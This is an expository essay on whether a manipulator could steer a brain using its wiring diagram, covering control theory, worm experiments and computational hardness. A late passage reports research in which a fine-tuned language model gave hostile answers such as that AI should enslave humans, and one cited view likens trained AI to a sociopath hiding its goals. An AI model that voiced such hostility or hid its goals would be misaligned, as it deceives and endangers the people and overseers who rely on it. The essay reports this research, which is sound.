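K = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The network is controllable exactly when K has rank n, which means that it has n columns of which none is a sum of multiples of the others. B describes where an input acts, AB where its effects are one step later, and A²B two steps later. Starting from rest, the manipulator can reach only states that are sums of multiples of K's columns. Taking more than n steps makes no new states reachable. If the rank is less than n, some states stay out of reach however strong the inputs are.

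### Two followers that cannot differ

Consider three neurons, of which the manipulator can drive only neuron 1. Neurons 2 and 3 both receive a connection from it, and each copies the value that neuron 1 had one step earlier:

x₁(t+1) = u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t)

x₃(t+1) = x₁(t)

If neurons 2 and 3 start equal, they stay equal, because they always copy the same number. The manipulator can turn both on or both off, but can't have one on and the other off. The network also fails Kalman's test. B is (1, 0, 0), AB is (0, 1, 1) and A²B is (0, 0, 0), so the rank is 2, and controlling three neurons requires a rank of 3.

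A manipulator who can reach only neuron 1 cannot, even in principle, control neurons 2 and 3 independently, despite knowing the wiring and the behaviour of every cell. A stronger input would still move both together, and a faster computer could not find an input that works, because none exists. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar network to show that a signal can reach every neuron without giving anyone control over them all. In that version, the two connections may differ in strength, but neurons 2 and 3 still keep a fixed ratio to each other if they start from rest. The manipulator needs a second input, to neuron 2 or neuron 3.

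He could also manage with one input if the followers differed even slightly. Suppose neuron 3 keeps a fraction d of its previous value and adds it to what it copies. Inputs of −1/d, then 1, then 0 will leave neuron 2 at 1 and neuron 3 at 0. The largest input has a size of 2 if d is 0.5, and 1,000 if d is 0.001. So whether the obstacle exists depends on a property of one cell that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

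*Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome* (Morone and Makse, 2019) reports symmetries in the circuit that worms use for crawling, meaning ways of exchanging neurons that leave the pattern of connections the same. Living cells are unlikely to match as exactly as neurons 2 and 3 do, so absolute obstacles of this kind are probably rare. Pairs of neurons that he can separate only with very large inputs may be more common.

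### A state reachable only on paper

Control energy measures how strong the manipulator's inputs have to be. It is the sum of the squared sizes of all the inputs, in the model's units, and is not an amount of electricity.

Take two neurons, with input to the first one only:

A = [[0.5, 0], [e, 0.5]], B = (1, 0)

Each neuron keeps half its value from one step to the next, and neuron 1 sends e times its value to neuron 2. The network passes Kalman's test if e is not exactly zero.

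Both neurons start at rest, and the manipulator wants neuron 1 at 0 and neuron 2 at 1 after two steps. Neuron 2 can get its value only from neuron 1, so the first input has to be 1/e. Half of this would still be in neuron 1 at the end, so the second input has to be −0.5/e to cancel it. The control energy is

(1/e)² + (0.5/e)² = 1.25/e²

If e is 0.1, the inputs are 10 and −5 and the energy is 125. If e is 0.01, the inputs are 100 and −50 and the energy is 12,500. Extra time doesn't help very much. Even with unlimited steps, the minimum energy needed to reach the same state is about a third as much.

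Neurons have limited firing rates. Suppose neuron 1 can only take inputs between -1 and 1. If e is 0.01, neuron 2 will then never rise above 0.04, however long the manipulator keeps pushing. The network still counts as controllable, because Kalman's test sets no limit on the inputs. A better instrument would help only if the limit were in the instrument. If the cell itself can't respond any more strongly, the manipulator has to reach neuron 2 by another route.

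Reaching a state is also different from staying in it, and a manipulator may need the state to last. A decision to sell a house, for example, has to last at least until somebody signs the papers. If the manipulator stops once neuron 2 is at 1, its value drops to 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 at the one after. He can't hold the network at (0, 1) through neuron 1, because neuron 2 would need constant input from neuron 1, which has to be at 0.

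### Finding the drivers

Kalman's test requires the actual values of the entries in A, while a connectome mainly shows which entries are zero. Structural controllability can be checked from the wiring alone. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of values for the non-zero entries would make it controllable. If one choice works, almost all of them do, and the exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as two cells whose activity fades at precisely the same rate.

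Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011) how to find the smallest set of "driver nodes", the points that need an input of their own. Their method pairs neurons along the connections, and each neuron can have at most one upstream partner and one downstream partner. When as many pairs as possible have been made, each neuron without an upstream partner needs an input from outside. If every neuron has an upstream partner, a single input is enough. In the three-neuron network, neuron 1 can be the upstream partner of neuron 2 or neuron 3 but not both. This leaves neuron 1 and one of the other two without an upstream partner, so the network needs two inputs.

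Liu and colleagues applied the method to many kinds of network and found that the number of drivers depends mainly on how many connections each node has. Sparse networks with very unevenly distributed connections are the hardest to control, while dense networks with evenly distributed connections need only a few drivers. The drivers tend not to be the best-connected nodes. This may be partly because a node with many incoming connections is more likely to be paired with an upstream node.

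Tu and colleagues used this method on the wiring of two worms, with about 200 neurons in each network. One network needed 18 drivers and the other needed 21. These numbers don't measure how much energy the control would take.

A manipulator rarely needs to control the whole network. To bend a finger, he needs to control only a few motor neurons. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the usual method overestimates how many drivers it takes to control a chosen subset of nodes. In a network that branches like a tree, one input can control any set of nodes that are all at different distances from it. For example, suppose neuron 3 received its signal through a relay cell, one step later than neuron 2. The manipulator could send neuron 3's value first and neuron 2's value one step later, and both would arrive together.

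### Killing neurons in a worm

Yan and colleagues used control theory to make predictions about living worms. A worm crawls backwards after a gentle touch on the front of its body and forwards after a touch on the back. They treated the touch-sensitive neurons as inputs and the worm's 95 body muscles as targets, in a network of 279 neurons. They calculated that 89 of the muscles were independently controllable in an intact worm. Then they deleted each of 103 classes of neuron from the network, one at a time, and recounted the controllable muscles.

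The number stayed the same for the great majority of classes but fell for nine. A second calculation, with the motor neurons as targets, added three classes. Earlier experiments had linked 11 of these 12 to movement, so the results for those 11 are a check on the method but not a test of new predictions. The twelfth was a single neuron, PDB, which nobody had linked to movement.

PDB is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to seven muscles in one part of the network, so five of those muscles can be controlled independently. Without PDB, the remaining four neurons can control at most four muscles independently, for the same reason that neuron 1 cannot control two followers. Tracing paths on the map would not have revealed this effect, because signals from the touch neurons can reach every muscle without PDB.

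The researchers killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and filmed how they moved. Normal worms usually bend towards the belly when they make a sharp turn. Worms without PDB did so in 63.8 percent of their sharp turns, compared with 81.9 percent for worms given a mock operation. Other differences in posture were statistically weaker.

The team also made predictions about individual cells in a class of six motor neurons called DD, which have broadly similar connections. They predicted that losing any one of DD04, DD05 or DD06 would reduce control, but losing any one of DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not. When they tested four of the six, worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less as they crawled forwards, and worms without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change. The DD03 result is less secure because it comes from only 21 worms. Errors in the map seem unlikely to explain these successes, because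 the predictions for PDB and the motor neuron classes still held when the researchers randomly altered as many as 100 links.

This is good evidence that a wiring diagram can reveal which neurons matter for control, even without the strengths of the connections. But Yan and colleagues only removed neurons; they did not steer a worm to a chosen state. They say that working out which inputs to give would require a model of neurons' nonlinear behaviour. The figure of 89 muscles also doesn't mean that an experimenter could put a worm in any chosen posture by stimulating its touch neurons, because the method doesn't account for the energy required. And the connectome alone is not enough to distinguish the control of two behaviours that use the same input and output neurons.

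### Controlling a human brain from one region

The MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory whose researchers did the laser surgery, suggests that the approach could be scaled up to human brains. A dispute about human brains, based on much coarser maps, was already under way.

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2014) asked in *Controllability of Brain Networks* whether input to a single region could control an entire brain. They scanned eight adults three times each with diffusion MRI and divided each brain into 234 regions. Each entry in A was the number of fibre paths that their software traced between two regions, after scaling. Diffusion MRI cannot show which way a fibre carries signals, so the model treats every connection as two-way.

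To measure how difficult control would be, they used a matrix called the controllability Gramian, which adds up the effects of inputs over time:

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. The smallest eigenvalue of W, λ, corresponds to the direction in which the network is hardest to push, and moving the network one unit in that direction takes a control energy of 1/λ. In the two-neuron example with e at 0.01, λ is about 0.00024, so reaching the hardest target takes about 4,200 units of energy. For human brains driven from one region, Gu and colleagues found an average λ of 2.5 × 10⁻²³, which gives an energy of about 4 × 10²². If the manipulator delivered that energy in a single step, the input would be 200 billion times as large as the intended change.

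Gu and colleagues concluded that a brain can be controlled from a single region in theory, but that doing so in practice is extremely hard. Tu and colleagues agreed about the difficulty but doubted that such control is possible even in theory. They argued that such a tiny λ can't be told apart from zero. Its standard deviation across the scans was about twice its average. Their own calculations on four other sets of scans produced averages slightly below zero. They then allowed a generous control energy of 10¹⁰ and looked for the smallest group of regions that could control the brain. In one set of scans with 110 regions, the group needed 46 to 52 regions, depending on the order in which they were added.

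*RE*, a 2019 reply by Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett, points out that a Gramian cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the negative values must be numerical errors. It also objects that the energy limit was arbitrary. To avoid the numerical problem, it relies on a proof in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* by Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017). According to the reply, the proof shows that these brain networks are controllable from any single region for almost all connection strengths.

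In their response, *Brain controllability* (2019), the critics Suweis, Tu and colleagues accept that this method may be suitable but say that nobody had systematically tested it on every region and data set. The method requires finding a route from the driven region that passes through every other region exactly once, which can take impractically long in a large network.

Even if the proof is right about the scans, it may not apply to a connectome, because it assumes two-way connections, while chemical synapses mostly work in one direction. The worm networks, which include direction, needed about 20 drivers. Pasqualetti and colleagues attribute this to the worm's network being simpler than a human brain's. Suweis and colleagues find that unconvincing, since about 7 percent of possible connections exist in the worm and nearly 8 percent in the human scans. Without a directed map of a human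 brain, it's hard to say who is right.

The two groups also disagree about whether control theory can identify useful places to stimulate. Gu and colleagues reported that densely connected regions are best at moving the brain into many easily reached states, while weakly connected ones are better for states that are hard to reach. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that they had rewired at random. In other comparisons in the reply, brains do differ from random networks, but Suweis and colleagues attribute this to how each group assigned strengths to the random connections. If the critics are right, a manipulator would learn little from these scores beyond how strongly each region is connected.

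Nobody in this dispute believes that anyone could fully control a brain through one region in practice. However, the figure of 4 × 10²² is for the hardest state to reach, and a manipulator may want one that is much easier. Gu and colleagues note that damage to a single region can have dramatic effects on thought and behaviour. Medaglia and colleagues think that one can probably only "guide" a brain, not fully control it. They suggest looking for inputs that let the brain's natural dynamics produce much of the desired change.

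### When neurons do not respond in proportion

Real neurons have thresholds and maximum firing rates, so doubling an input doesn't always double the response. A linear model approximates such a system near one particular state. Liu and Barabási illustrate this with a stick balanced on a palm. When the stick is nearly upright, the equation for its angle is almost linear, and Kalman's test correctly implies that moving the hand can keep the stick up. In the full equation, the hand's effect is multiplied by the cosine of the stick's angle from vertical. If the stick has fallen flat, the cosine is zero, so moving the hand horizontally has no effect on the angle.

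Linear results carry over to nonlinear systems to some extent. Yan and colleagues explain that if the linear approximation is controllable along a certain path, the nonlinear system is controllable along it too. But Suweis and colleagues point out that very large inputs take a network far from the state where the approximation is accurate. A future instrument therefore could not really steer a brain by supplying an energy of 4 × 10²², because the brain would stop behaving like the linear model long before it had received that much.

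Thresholds and limits can make steering harder, as with neuron C, which might need two inputs at once, but they can also make it easier. A neuron that excites itself strongly enough can keep firing after a single brief input, which neuron 2 in the linear example could not do. Similarly, when a modulator switched the simulated animal from a gallop to a trot, the network largely generated the new gait itself. If decisions resemble such stable patterns, a manipulator might need only a well-placed input, but would be limited to patterns the brain can sustain.

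The problem of the two followers remains in nonlinear networks. If two neurons obey the same rule, receive the same input and start in the same state, they will never differ, whatever the rule. Random noise in the cells could separate them, but the manipulator couldn't choose which one switched on. Mathematicians have no general test for nonlinear networks as simple as Kalman's, so the manipulator may have to study each target separately in a realistic model of a brain.

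### Access to every neuron

Suppose the manipulator can drive every neuron individually. The network then passes Kalman's test whatever its wiring. Even a set of neurons with no connections at all is controllable if he drives every one of them, as the example that Pasqualetti and colleagues give implies. To produce a chosen state x* at the next step, he supplies

u(t) = x* − A x(t)

This removes the obstacles in both examples. He can drive neuron 2 directly, turning it on without turning on neuron 3. In the two-neuron network, reaching (0, 1) from rest takes an energy of 1, however weak the connection between the neurons is.

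Perfect instruments would presumably include an input to every neuron. The reductionist therefore seems right that the third claim is true in principle, at least for states the cells can physically enter, and that such states are unreachable only when access is limited. But in the formula, the term −A x(t) cancels everything the network was about to do, and x* replaces it with the manipulator's choice. If he does this at every step, the connections make no difference to what happens, and he could produce the same sequence of activity in unconnected neurons.

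In that case he also has little use for the connectome. If his instruments can fix each neuron's activity outright, instead of adding to it, he can impose a state without knowing A. But he does need to know which states to impose, and in what order, because the brain is no longer producing them. If the woman's husband asks why she wants to move, the manipulator has to work out her answer and write it into her neurons a fraction of a second at a time. He has replaced the workings of her brain with his own equipment, which now computes her answer.

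If he instead imposes a state once and then stops, her brain continues from the starting point he chose, but according to its own rules, and what she does next depends on her memories and surroundings. This is steering in the ordinary sense, though its effect may not last. In the two-neuron network, the state (0, 1) fades to (0, 0.5) one step after he stops. Any memories and preferences stored in the woman's synapses would remain, and might soon lead her back to wanting to keep the house.

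For a longer-lasting effect, he could change the synapses, which in the linear model means changing the entries of A. Minnick and colleagues similarly weakened connections in their simulated fly to make it avoid an odour. The altered network still produces its own activity, but it is not quite the same network as before.

Some cases fall between steering and replacement. To hold the two-neuron network at (0, 1) with access to both cells, the manipulator has to add 0.5 to neuron 2 at every step, while the neuron supplies the other 0.5. There may be no exact point where steering becomes replacement, but the less the manipulator supplies, the more he depends on the woman's brain to behave as he predicted.

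## How hard it is to find the right intervention

Even if some input would lead the woman to sell her house, and the manipulator's instruments can deliver it, he still has to find it. The reductionist's fourth claim is that he can, if only by trying one input after another on a faithful emulation of her brain, resetting it after each failure, until the emulation decides to sell. How long that takes depends on how many inputs he has to try.

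### Trying everything

The worm is a good place to start counting because it has only 302 neurons. If an experimenter picks five of them to switch on together, the number of different sets is

(302 × 301 × 300 × 299 × 298) / 120 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

Dividing by 120 avoids counting the same five neurons once for each of their 120 possible orders. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would finish in 20 seconds.

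Most behaviour lasts longer than a moment, though, and steering it may take a series of choices. Two choices in a row give about 4 × 10²⁰ sequences, which would take the same computer 13,000 years to search. Ten give about 10¹⁰³, which would take more than 10⁷⁶ times the age of the universe. Faster hardware makes little difference, because each extra choice multiplies the work by 20 billion. Choosing five of a human brain's 100 billion neurons for a single moment already gives about 8 × 10⁵² possibilities.

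These figures are for the worst case, in which only one sequence works and a failed attempt gives no clue to it. If one sequence in a million works, random guessing will find one after about a million attempts, however long the full list is. Clues can help even more. An experimenter who can tell after each choice whether the worm is still on course can settle the ten choices one at a time, which takes at most 10 × 2 × 10¹⁰ trials, or 200 seconds. Similarly, a lock with a thirty-digit code would open within 300 attempts if it clicked at every correct digit. The manipulator therefore needs to know whether a brain gives this kind of feedback, which a well-made lock does not.

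### Choosing which neurons to drive

In a linear network, the manipulator can calculate the input he needs instead of searching blindly for it. If he can drive every neuron, the calculation takes only about one multiplication per connection. With Seung's figures of 100 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each, that comes to 10¹⁵ multiplications, and the fastest supercomputers do more than 10¹⁸ a second. If he can drive only certain neurons, he has to solve a set of linear equations, which a laptop can do almost instantly for a network the size of the worm's.

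Deciding where to put the inputs is harder when only a few are available. In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2013) asked how few neurons must be driven to make a known linear network controllable. The activity of such a network is usually a combination of separate patterns, each growing or fading at its own rate. The inputs must affect every pattern, but each pattern can be affected only through certain neurons. Suppose one pattern can be affected through neuron 1 or 2, another through 2 or 3, and a third through 1 or 3. No single neuron is then enough to affect all three patterns, but any two neurons are.

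With thousands of patterns, this becomes the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For 302 neurons, a method that takes n² steps would need about 91,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 8 × 10⁹⁰.

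Olshevsky proved that anyone can turn a hitting set puzzle into a network, so finding the smallest set of neurons is NP-hard too. Even guaranteeing an answer within a certain multiple of log *n* of the smallest is NP-hard. (The quick pairing method for finding driver nodes doesn't contradict this. It counts independent inputs, each of which may go to several neurons, and it doesn't use the actual strengths of the connections.)

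But a simple method does almost as well as the theory allows. It adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that makes the most new states reachable. Olshevsky tried this on 10,000 random networks of up to 100 nodes. It found a single node that was enough in 9,990 of them, and two nodes in the other ten. He had no theoretical explanation for these results, which also don't account for control energy.

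Our manipulator needs to reach only one state, but finding the fewest neurons for that is, surprisingly, harder than finding the fewest for reaching every state. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Sparsity in control problems*, that adding neurons one at a time no longer works reliably. An input that pushes one neuron the right way may push another the wrong way, so it looks useless until a second input cancels the side effect. Under standard assumptions, no quick method can guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the best one, even though that factor grows faster than any power of log *n*. This remains true if the manipulator accepts some error in the final state.

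Ballotta and colleagues go too far in concluding that even a slight improvement on driving every neuron is out of reach. *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (2017), which contains the original proof, leaves open whether a quick method could come within a factor of √n of the smallest number of neurons needed, where n is the number in the network. In a network of 10,000 neurons where three would be enough, such a method would use at most 300. Nobody had found one, so driving every neuron remained the best quick method with a guarantee.

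All of this hardness comes from having to limit the inputs used. A reductionist who assumes the manipulator has perfect instruments can therefore set it aside for linear networks. Cruder instruments make the calculation harder, so the computational difficulty depends partly on the engineering difficulty.

### Networks of switches

Real neurons have thresholds, and for networks with thresholds the calculation can be hard even when the manipulator knows exactly where his inputs go. In *On the Complexity of Finding Control Strategies for Boolean Networks*, Akutsu, Hayashida and colleagues (2005) studied a model in which every node is either on or off. At each step, each node follows a fixed rule, such as switching on if both of its inputs were on. Biologists use these networks mainly to model genes, but they could represent neuron C, with its threshold of 1 or 2, equally well. An outsider sets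 the values of some control nodes at every step. The task is to find settings that take the network from a given state to a desired one in a given number of steps, or to report that none exist.

Akutsu and colleagues proved that finding the right intervention is NP-hard by building the logic puzzle 3SAT out of nodes. In a small example, a manipulator controls the switches P, Q, R and S and wants a group of neurons to fire together. One of them fires if P is on, Q is on or R is off. Another fires if P is off, R is on or S is on. It is easy to make either neuron fire alone, because seven of the eight ways to set its three switches work. But a setting that makes one fire may stop another from firing. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but 300 switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and in the worst cases the work required by every known method grows exponentially with the number of switches.

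Ordinary components are enough to create the puzzle. A neuron that is active by default behaves like the first one in the example if P and Q excite it, R inhibits it, and its threshold is right. Akutsu and colleagues say their result applies to any model of a biological system that can represent such conditions.

The problem can still be hard with only one control node. If its signals travel by routes of different lengths, its settings from different times can arrive together and act like separate switches. Accepting a result that is only nearly right doesn't help in the worst case either. Akutsu and colleagues add a node that comes on only if every condition is met, and then many more nodes that copy it. When the copies are the target, they are either all right or all wrong, so an attempt that meets all but one of the conditions looks no better than one that meets very few.

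The right intervention is much easier to find if the network's connections form a tree, with no loops and no paths that split and rejoin, because the branches leading into a node then can't interfere with each other. Someone can start at the control nodes and work out, for each node and each step, whether it can be on and whether it can be off. The work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of steps. *Control of Boolean networks* (Akutsu, Hayashida and colleagues, 2007) extended the method to networks with a few loops when the number of steps is small, but nervous systems have a great many loops.

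One can also rewrite a network of switches exactly as a linear network and then apply the standard tests for controllability. But as Liu and Barabási point out, N switches become a linear network of size 2ᴺ. For the worm, that network would have far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Questions about the long run

The manipulator may also want to know what happens after he stops, for instance whether the woman will ever go back on her decision. Questions about whether something will ever happen can be harder still. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (2018) proves that deciding whether a network of switches can get from one state to another is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE problems are those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete ones are the hardest of these. To follow a network of 302 switches,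 the computer only has to store the present state and a count of the steps so far, but it might have to go through nearly all of the 8 × 10⁹⁰ states before reaching the one in question.

Even very simple rules can make a network's behaviour hard to predict. In *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks*, Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2015) studied networks in which each node copies the majority of its neighbours, and asked whether a particular node would ever switch on. If all the nodes update together, or one after another, the network soon settles and a short simulation gives the answer. If they update in groups, one group at a time, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The easy cases depend on every connection running both ways, which is not true of most synapses.

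For one idealised kind of network, no amount of computation is enough to predict what the network will do in every case. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) let each unit hold a value between 0 and 1 with as many digits as it needs, so the value can act as a memory. A unit at 0.3172 stores the digits 3, 1, 7 and 2, and dividing its value by ten and adding 0.5 puts a 5 at the front, giving 0.53172. They proved that these networks can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory could, and that a single network of about 1,000 units can run any program. Alan Turing had shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no procedure can tell, for every such network, whether a given unit will ever reach zero.

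*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no single method can check every recurrent neural network for a given property of what it computes, as opposed to how it computes it. One such property is whether small changes to the input leave the output nearly the same. The only exceptions are properties that all networks have or that none have. A particular network may still be easy to analyse.

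If brains were like these networks, finding an intervention could involve a logical difficulty that even unlimited computation would not remove. But the proofs depend on a precision that cells don't have. To store a million digits, a neuron would have to hold its voltage steady to one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and random noise would wipe out all but the first few digits. If each of the worm's neurons had a thousand distinguishable levels, the whole network would have 10⁹⁰⁶ states. Because that number is finite, a network without noise would eventually start repeating itself, so a long enough simulation would answer any question about its future. With noise, the manipulator could predict only probabilities.

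He also doesn't need to know what the emulation would do forever. If the sale will go through within a month, he can run the emulation for a simulated month and see what happens. With a fixed deadline, then, neither undecidability nor PSPACE-completeness is much of an obstacle. NP-hardness is still an obstacle, because an intervention that takes only a few seconds, and that he could check quickly on the emulation, may be very hard to find.

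### Easy in practice?

Proofs of NP-hardness concern the worst networks anyone can construct, which evolution may not have produced. The evidence from biology is fairly encouraging for the reductionist. *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks* (2020) examined 49 published models of biological networks. Left alone, each network settles into one of its attractors, which are states or repeating cycles of states. The researchers calculated how many nodes someone would have to hold fixed to make a network settle into a chosen attractor. On average, this number grew only with the logarithm of the number of attractors. For example, if each fixed node roughly halves the remaining possibilities, ten nodes can pick out one attractor from a thousand.

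However, *Difficult control is related to instability in biologically inspired Boolean networks* (2024) reports that it is possible to construct networks that need far more nodes, and that finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general. Clark, Lee and colleagues proved in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Control of Biological Regulatory Networks* that no quick method can guarantee even a useful approximation to the smallest set, unless every problem in NP has a quick solution. These results are compatible with the finding about the 49 networks, because a problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in most cases that arise in practice.

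The more important limitation is that the finding covers only attractors the network already has. It may apply to a woman who has been half thinking of selling for years, if her brain can already settle into something like a decision to sell. The 49 models are also much smaller than a brain, and nobody has done the same calculation for a human brain.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Understanding a system can make a search unnecessary. A programmer who knows where a game stores the number of starting lives can change it from three to ten without trying edits at random. A complete map might give a manipulator the same advantage if it showed him how the brain works.

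Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and other early home computers. They had the complete wiring diagram, could record every transistor at every moment, and could repeat any experiment exactly. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience, as though they didn't know how it worked.

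One way to study a brain is to destroy part of it and see what goes wrong. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested this method on a simulated chip running three video games, removing one transistor at a time. Removing a little under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and removing about as many stopped all three. Some removals stopped only one game, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, each does a small, general job that one game happened to depend on and the others didn't. In another test, the activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in drawing it.

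Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information. The analysis did not recover engineers' description of the chip in terms of parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic.

Without understanding the chip, someone could have used the list of transistors to stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running, but the list would have been almost no help in making Donkey Kong start with ten lives. The chip may also be an unfair test. It has hardly any spare parts, whereas a brain usually keeps working after losing a single cell, and methods designed for brains may suit them better. Still, the experiment is good evidence that complete data about a mechanism and the usual methods of analysis don't automatically produce the understanding that would make a search unnecessary.

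### Following the slope

Artificial neural networks are more like brains than a chip is, and people who work on connectomes compare these networks to brains. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the brains of five small mammals, partly to help developers design safer AI systems. They call our understanding of why the leading AI systems choose one action over another "remarkably hazy". Yet the developers of these systems have a better map of them than any neuroscientist has of a brain. They can read and change every weight, the number that sets the strength of one connection, and run the network as often as they like.

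The lack of understanding hasn't stopped developers from changing what these networks do. They use gradient descent, a search in which every attempt gives a clue to the next. Take a very small network, in which an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂, so that the output is y = w₁w₂. Somebody wants an output of 1. The error is

E = (y − 1)²

and the slopes show how quickly the error changes with each weight:

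∂E/∂w₁ = 2(y − 1)w₂

∂E/∂w₂ = 2(y − 1)w₁

If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1, the output is 0.5 and the slopes are −1 and −0.5. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives 0.6 and 1.05, which raises the output to 0.63. A second step raises it to about 0.74, and further steps bring it as close to 1 as desired.

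The same procedure works with billions of weights, and nobody has to know what any of them is for. Testing each weight separately would take billions of runs, but an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error and finds all the slopes at once, using about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs.

Gradient descent can also adjust the input instead of the weights, which is closer to what a manipulator would do to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used the slopes to alter a photograph of a panda in a single step, so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The network they were testing then classified it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Trying every possible change to the picture would have been as infeasible as trying all 10¹⁰³ sequences on the worm.

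These successes are the best evidence that manipulation can work in practice despite the proofs of hardness. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training a network of only three units to fit a set of examples is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Developers nevertheless train enormous networks every day using gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee the best answer but very often finds one that is good enough. A manipulator, too, needs only an intervention that is good enough.

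### Changes that spread

The manipulator's task is to make the woman sell her house, presumably without turning her into a different person. Gradient descent reduces only the error someone has specified, so anything that error doesn't measure can change.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported an example of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. When they then asked it a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

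The model now wrote insecure code, as intended, and someone who tested only its code would have counted the training as a complete success. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. The hostility therefore depended on the
context in which the code appeared as well as on the code itself. Changing a person's readiness to sell a house might similarly change how she handles money in general, and the manipulator would find out only if he thought to check.

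This kind of damage may be easy to repair once somebody notices it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to return an affected model to normal. With full access to a network, a developer can repeatedly test and repair it. Precise changes may therefore still be possible, but the evidence shows that a precise target doesn't guarantee one.

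To Marblestone and Payne, training a system's outward behaviour seems to leave its inner drives and hidden goals untouched. They compare such a system to a sociopath who has learned to appear cooperative. If they are right, a manipulator who corrected the emulation until it agreed to sell might find that it still wanted to stay.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Gradient descent works so well on artificial networks partly because their designers chose components that suit it. In most of these networks, a small change to a weight produces a small change in the output. A spiking neuron, however, either fires or doesn't. If its voltage stays a little below the threshold, a slightly stronger input doesn't change its output, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Modellers often get round this by replacing the sudden jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the slopes. Lappalainen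 and colleagues used gradient descent to fit their model of the fly's visual system, so it can cope with real wiring, at least in a smooth model.

Training an artificial network also typically changes a very large number of weights, each by a tiny amount. A computer can do that by overwriting a file, but in a brain somebody would have to adjust a vast number of synapses one by one. The manipulator would therefore have to look for an intervention that involves far fewer changes, and restrictions like this made several of the problems above hard.

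On the other hand, a brain already changes its own synapses when it learns. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone thinks the brain's reward functions, which determine what it learns to pursue, matter more than its architecture. A manipulator who controlled the brain's reward signals could reward steps in the desired direction, and learning would make the changes to the synapses. Animal trainers do something like this without a connectome, but it is slow and works only if the subject sometimes does something worth rewarding.

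The most serious difference is that a developer searches on the network she wants to change, while the manipulator has to search on a copy. A small error in the copy may matter little if he tries only a few inputs, but a search through millions picks out those that score best on the copy, and some of them will score well only because the copy is wrong. If an emulation had an undetected fault like the runaway loop in the simulated fly's smell system, the search could pick inputs that work by exciting the loop, and those inputs would not have that effect in the animal.

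The panda photograph is an example of this problem. If someone had used that network as a model of human vision, the search would have succeeded, returning the slightly altered picture as the way to make a person see a gibbon, but people who look at that picture see a panda.

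## Predicting an agent who reacts

Suppose the manipulator has found an input that makes the emulation sell the house, and the emulation has no faults for the input to exploit. He still has to use it on the woman herself, whose brain already differs slightly from the copy. She may get a call from her sister that afternoon, or notice that somebody is trying to influence her. The reductionist's fifth claim is that the manipulator can allow for all of this.

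### How long a prediction lasts

Every measurement of a brain contains some error. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an initial error δ₀ becomes, after time t,

δ(t) = δ₀ eʳᵗ

where e is about 2.718 and r is the rate of growth. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) uses this law for model networks of neurons and calls the average rate the largest Lyapunov exponent. If it is negative, small errors shrink.

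If the manipulator can tolerate an error of Δ, his prediction holds for about

T = (1/r) ln(Δ/δ₀)

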